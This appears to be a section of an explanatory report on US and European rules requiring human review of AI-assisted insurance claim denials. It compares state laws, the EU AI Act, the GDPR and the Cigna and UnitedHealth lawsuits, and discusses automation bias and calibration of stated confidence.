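RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more states that passed laws on AI in health coverage in 2026. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force, and those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois follows in 2028 with a law on downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed.

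These laws leave large gaps. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that almost all of them concern medical necessity, so they may not cover a denial made because the policy excludes the treatment. The roof denial rests on such an exclusion. State laws also probably don't apply to self-funded plans, in which an employer pays its workers' claims itself. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in one of these plans. A federal law, ERISA, requires the plans to give every claim a "full and fair" review, but the government has not explained what that means when AI is involved.

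### How independent the reviewer must be

The laws also differ in what they demand of the reviewer. The table compares four kinds of rule with the interface designs discussed earlier.

| Rule for a denial | Where | What the insurer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not be the sole basis, and a qualified person decides | Iowa | Show the reviewer a recommended denial to approve |
| A clinician decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances | California, Washington | The same, if the clinician also considers the records |
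| The reviewer exercises independent medical judgement | Utah, from January 2027 | The same, if the reviewer does not rely on the recommendation alone |
| The reviewer analyses the claim independently of the AI, then checks its output | Florida bill, not passed | Ask for the reviewer's decision before showing the AI's |

None of these rules would allow the veto design, in which a denial goes out automatically at a set time unless someone stops it. But a reviewer in Iowa who skims a recommendation and approves it might comply with the state's law, since a qualified person has made the decision. Georgia's law also prohibits AI from superseding the judgement of the clinician who takes part in the review, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend* (2026). That protects a clinician who disagrees with the AI, but it does not require the clinician to examine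 the recommendation closely enough to notice a reason to disagree.

The Florida bill was stricter and broader. Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) covered insurers generally, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations, so it could have applied to the roof claim. Before a claim could be denied, a qualified person had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI, review the accuracy of the AI's output and then determine that the claim was not payable. The House passed the bill on March 5, 2026, despite opposition from the business lobby AIF, and it died in a Senate committee eight days later, as FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* records.

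A Louisiana bill, which also failed, would have put the burden of proof on the insurer. According to Becker's *Louisiana bill would require human review of AI-driven coverage denials*, a denial to which AI had materially contributed would have been presumed invalid unless the insurer could show documented clinical judgement reached without relying on the algorithm. That would have been hard to show if the reviewer had already seen "deny, 95%" on the screen. The safest way to comply would have been to hide the recommendation until the reviewer had decided.

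### Federal rules and the threat to state laws

Under federal regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, private Medicare Advantage plans may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny services, although the rules don't mention AI. The federal government is also testing AI in six states, where it has hired technology companies to help decide whether traditional Medicare will cover certain services.

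Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the Justice Department set up a task force to bring those challenges in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). The administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving states' general power to protect consumers. It is unclear whether a rule about insurance denials would be overridden or preserved. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state laws by itself.

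### Home and car claims

For the roof claim, the most widespread American rule on AI is guidance based on a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a group of state insurance regulators, adopted in 2023. At least 25 states had issued such guidance by April 2026. The bulletin covers every type of insurance that states regulate, and it applies to claims handling. Insurers must make sure that decisions supported by AI comply with existing insurance law, and regulators can ask how insurers validate, test and audit their systems. KFF's account of the bulletin mentions no requirement that a person make every denial.

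New Jersey has adopted the bulletin (Anderson Kill, *New Jersey Adopts NAIC Protocol for Use of AI in Insurance*), and its legislators have proposed going further. Bill A5494 would bar insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a homeowner, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). In late November, lawmakers were weighing four bills on AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*).

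A penalty of this kind would apply whether or not the denial was right, so extra confidence would not help the insurer avoid it. If a review costs $30 and the penalty is the full $5,000, skipping the review saves money only if the chance of a penalty is below 0.6%. The deterrent therefore depends on how often regulators find automatic denials.

Colorado took a different approach in a 2021 law against unfair discrimination in insurance. The law covers algorithms that use external consumer data. According to a summary on Mondaq, this includes machine learning that only informs a human decision, so the law still applies to an insurer when an adjuster signs off.

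### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims decisions. A system that only recommends whether to pay a roof claim would therefore normally fall outside these duties. A separate entry covers public authorities that use AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, including healthcare.

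Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices. Another article may help more, because it requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list.

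The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, matters more to a claims desk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the claimant give their view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

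Under the European rule, an insurer that could show automatic decisions were necessary for its contracts might deny a roof claim by machine and offer human review afterwards. California's rule for medical claims requires human review before a denial. The difference matters because the European safeguard helps only claimants who ask for review, and few Americans appeal.

German law explicitly treats payments and denials differently. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer fully automate a decision on an insurance claim if the decision grants the claimant's request. It also allows automated decisions based on binding fee rules for medical treatment, as long as anyone whose request the insurer does not grant in full can obtain human intervention.

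Article 22 can apply even when a person is involved in the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a denial could count as automated if the adjuster routinely followed the AI's score. But the case was about loans, and a court might treat an adjuster who also reads the claim file differently.

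### What the rules do to stated confidence

In the earlier example with unequal costs, a law that forbids automatic denial removes the 97% threshold for automatic denial but leaves the 70% threshold for automatic payment unchanged. A person must then review every denial, even one marked 99.9%, though the insurer can still use confidence to decide which denials the reviewer should examine most closely.

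The laws cover the accuracy of the system's stated confidence in much less detail. California requires insurers to review a tool's performance and outcomes periodically "to maximize accuracy and reliability". Alabama requires an annual certification that covers accuracy monitoring, and Colorado's new health law requires periodic accuracy audits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the systems are and which metrics they used. None of these provisions specifies a calibration test. The claims desk's system could pass an accuracy audit with 85% overall accuracy, even though one in four of the denials it marked as 95% confident was wrong. Regulators could probably request calibration figures under the commissioners' bulletin, which covers validation and testing.

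These provisions also do not specifically require a record of the confidence that the reviewer saw. The Florida bill came closest. It would have required insurers to document the basis for each denial, "including any information provided by" an AI system, which arguably covers a percentage on the screen. Without such a record, nobody can later compare the system's confidence in denied claims with their outcomes, or tell whether a reviewer signed a doubtful denial because the screen showed 95%.

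### The argument for mandatory review

The case for requiring a person to decide every denial rests on three premises:

1. The reviewer has time to examine the claim.
2. The reviewer has information that does not come from the AI.
3. The reviewer will disagree when the AI is wrong.

If all three hold, review stops wrongful denials before they reach claimants. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth put each premise in doubt.

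The Cigna case concerns the first two. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Customers then sued in California, alleging that the doctors signed off denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software that doesn't use AI, that it speeds up payment to doctors, and that the patients had already received their care.

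If the allegation is true, a licensed doctor was formally responsible for each denial but lacked the time and information to judge it. The doctor's approval would therefore be no evidence that the denials were right, although they could have been, for example if the software matched each bill correctly against a list of covered tests.

The UnitedHealth case is mainly about the third premise. A suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool's predictions to end payment for nursing care against the advice of patients' own doctors. They also allege that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and faced discipline if they didn't. Even with plenty of time and a full medical record, reviewers in that position might not disagree with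 the prediction. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care and that the company's physicians make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

The suit also alleges a 90% error rate, because patients won about nine in ten of their appeals. Like the appeal figures in the previous section, this is an overturn rate for a very small group, not an error rate for all denials. The plaintiffs say about 0.2% of patients appeal, so successful appeals would account for only about 0.18% of denials.

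In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrode them. The judge let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and bad faith, partly because the plan documents described decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The following month, another judge let parts of the Cigna case continue. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' account as true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim, so neither ruling was a finding about how the companies used their tools. KFF reported in May 2026 that the class actions over such algorithms were still in court.

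In a related case, now settled, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing the medical necessity of each one. The company agreed to a fund for people whose claims it had improperly denied. KFF notes that the process may not have involved AI, and the settlement leaves open how a court would have ruled.

### Speed, consistency and signatures

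Insurers and their suppliers reply that automation makes decisions faster and more consistent. Human reviewers do disagree, as the experts who checked *InsClaimBench* did on about 9% of yes-or-no questions. Requiring human review at every confidence level can also waste effort. If a denial has a 99.9% chance of being right and a wrongful denial costs 10, a review costs 0.3 and prevents an expected loss of 0.01. Policyholders may pay for such reviews through their premiums.

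This reply has three weaknesses. Speed benefits the claimant mainly when the insurer pays, and these laws don't restrict automatic approval. Consistency is valuable only if the system is right, since a system that misreads a clause about storm damage will misread it in every claim after a hailstorm. The 99.9% figure also has to be accurate, and Lonkar's formula requires 2,995 error-free test cases to support it. Few insurers could assemble that many independent denials with reliable outcomes, and the laws described here don't require them to do so.

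Critics of automated denials have a different worry, that reviewers may sign denials without properly examining them. Of the claims desk's 100 denials marked 95%, 25 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would stop all 25, but one no more alert than the testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands would stop only three or four. Signing could also cause trouble for the reviewer, because California requires a denial sent to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. That person may then have to defend a decision they had no time to examine.

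Some reporting rules could help expose this. A bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly would make insurers report the average time reviewers spend on each claim and on each denial, along with the shares of claims appealed and denials reversed. Such a report would have revealed an average of 1.2 seconds. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of denials made with the help of AI, and Maryland requires quarterly reports on whether insurers used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. Those figures show how widely insurers use AI, but not whether reviewers read the files.

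Time spent is an imperfect measure too, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. A regulator could learn more from how many planted errors reviewers catch. There is still a strong case for mandatory review of denials, where the claimant bears most of the harm and the insurer saves money. But if the law says who must decide a claim without guaranteeing that person time, evidence and freedom to disagree, the insurer decides whether to provide them.

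### What the public wants

Most Americans do not want AI to decide health insurance claims alone. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, only 5% were open to AI making these decisions without human review, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls*). People were less open to AI for this task than for any of the other seven healthcare tasks in the survey. For translation, 26% would let AI work alone and 12% wanted it to have no role.

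Among Asian Americans, 65% were open to AI having some role in claims decisions, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black Americans. Distrust of insurers may explain part of the general reluctance. Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026), a report on the survey from November, notes that people trust doctors more than insurance companies to use AI in patients' interests.

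The published results group all decisions on insurance claims together, so they don't show how many people would object to an AI system that could only approve claims. They also cover only health insurance, and people may feel differently about a claim for a damaged roof. The 46% who want no AI at all want a stricter rule than any of the American laws described here, since even California lets software recommend a denial for a clinician to consider.
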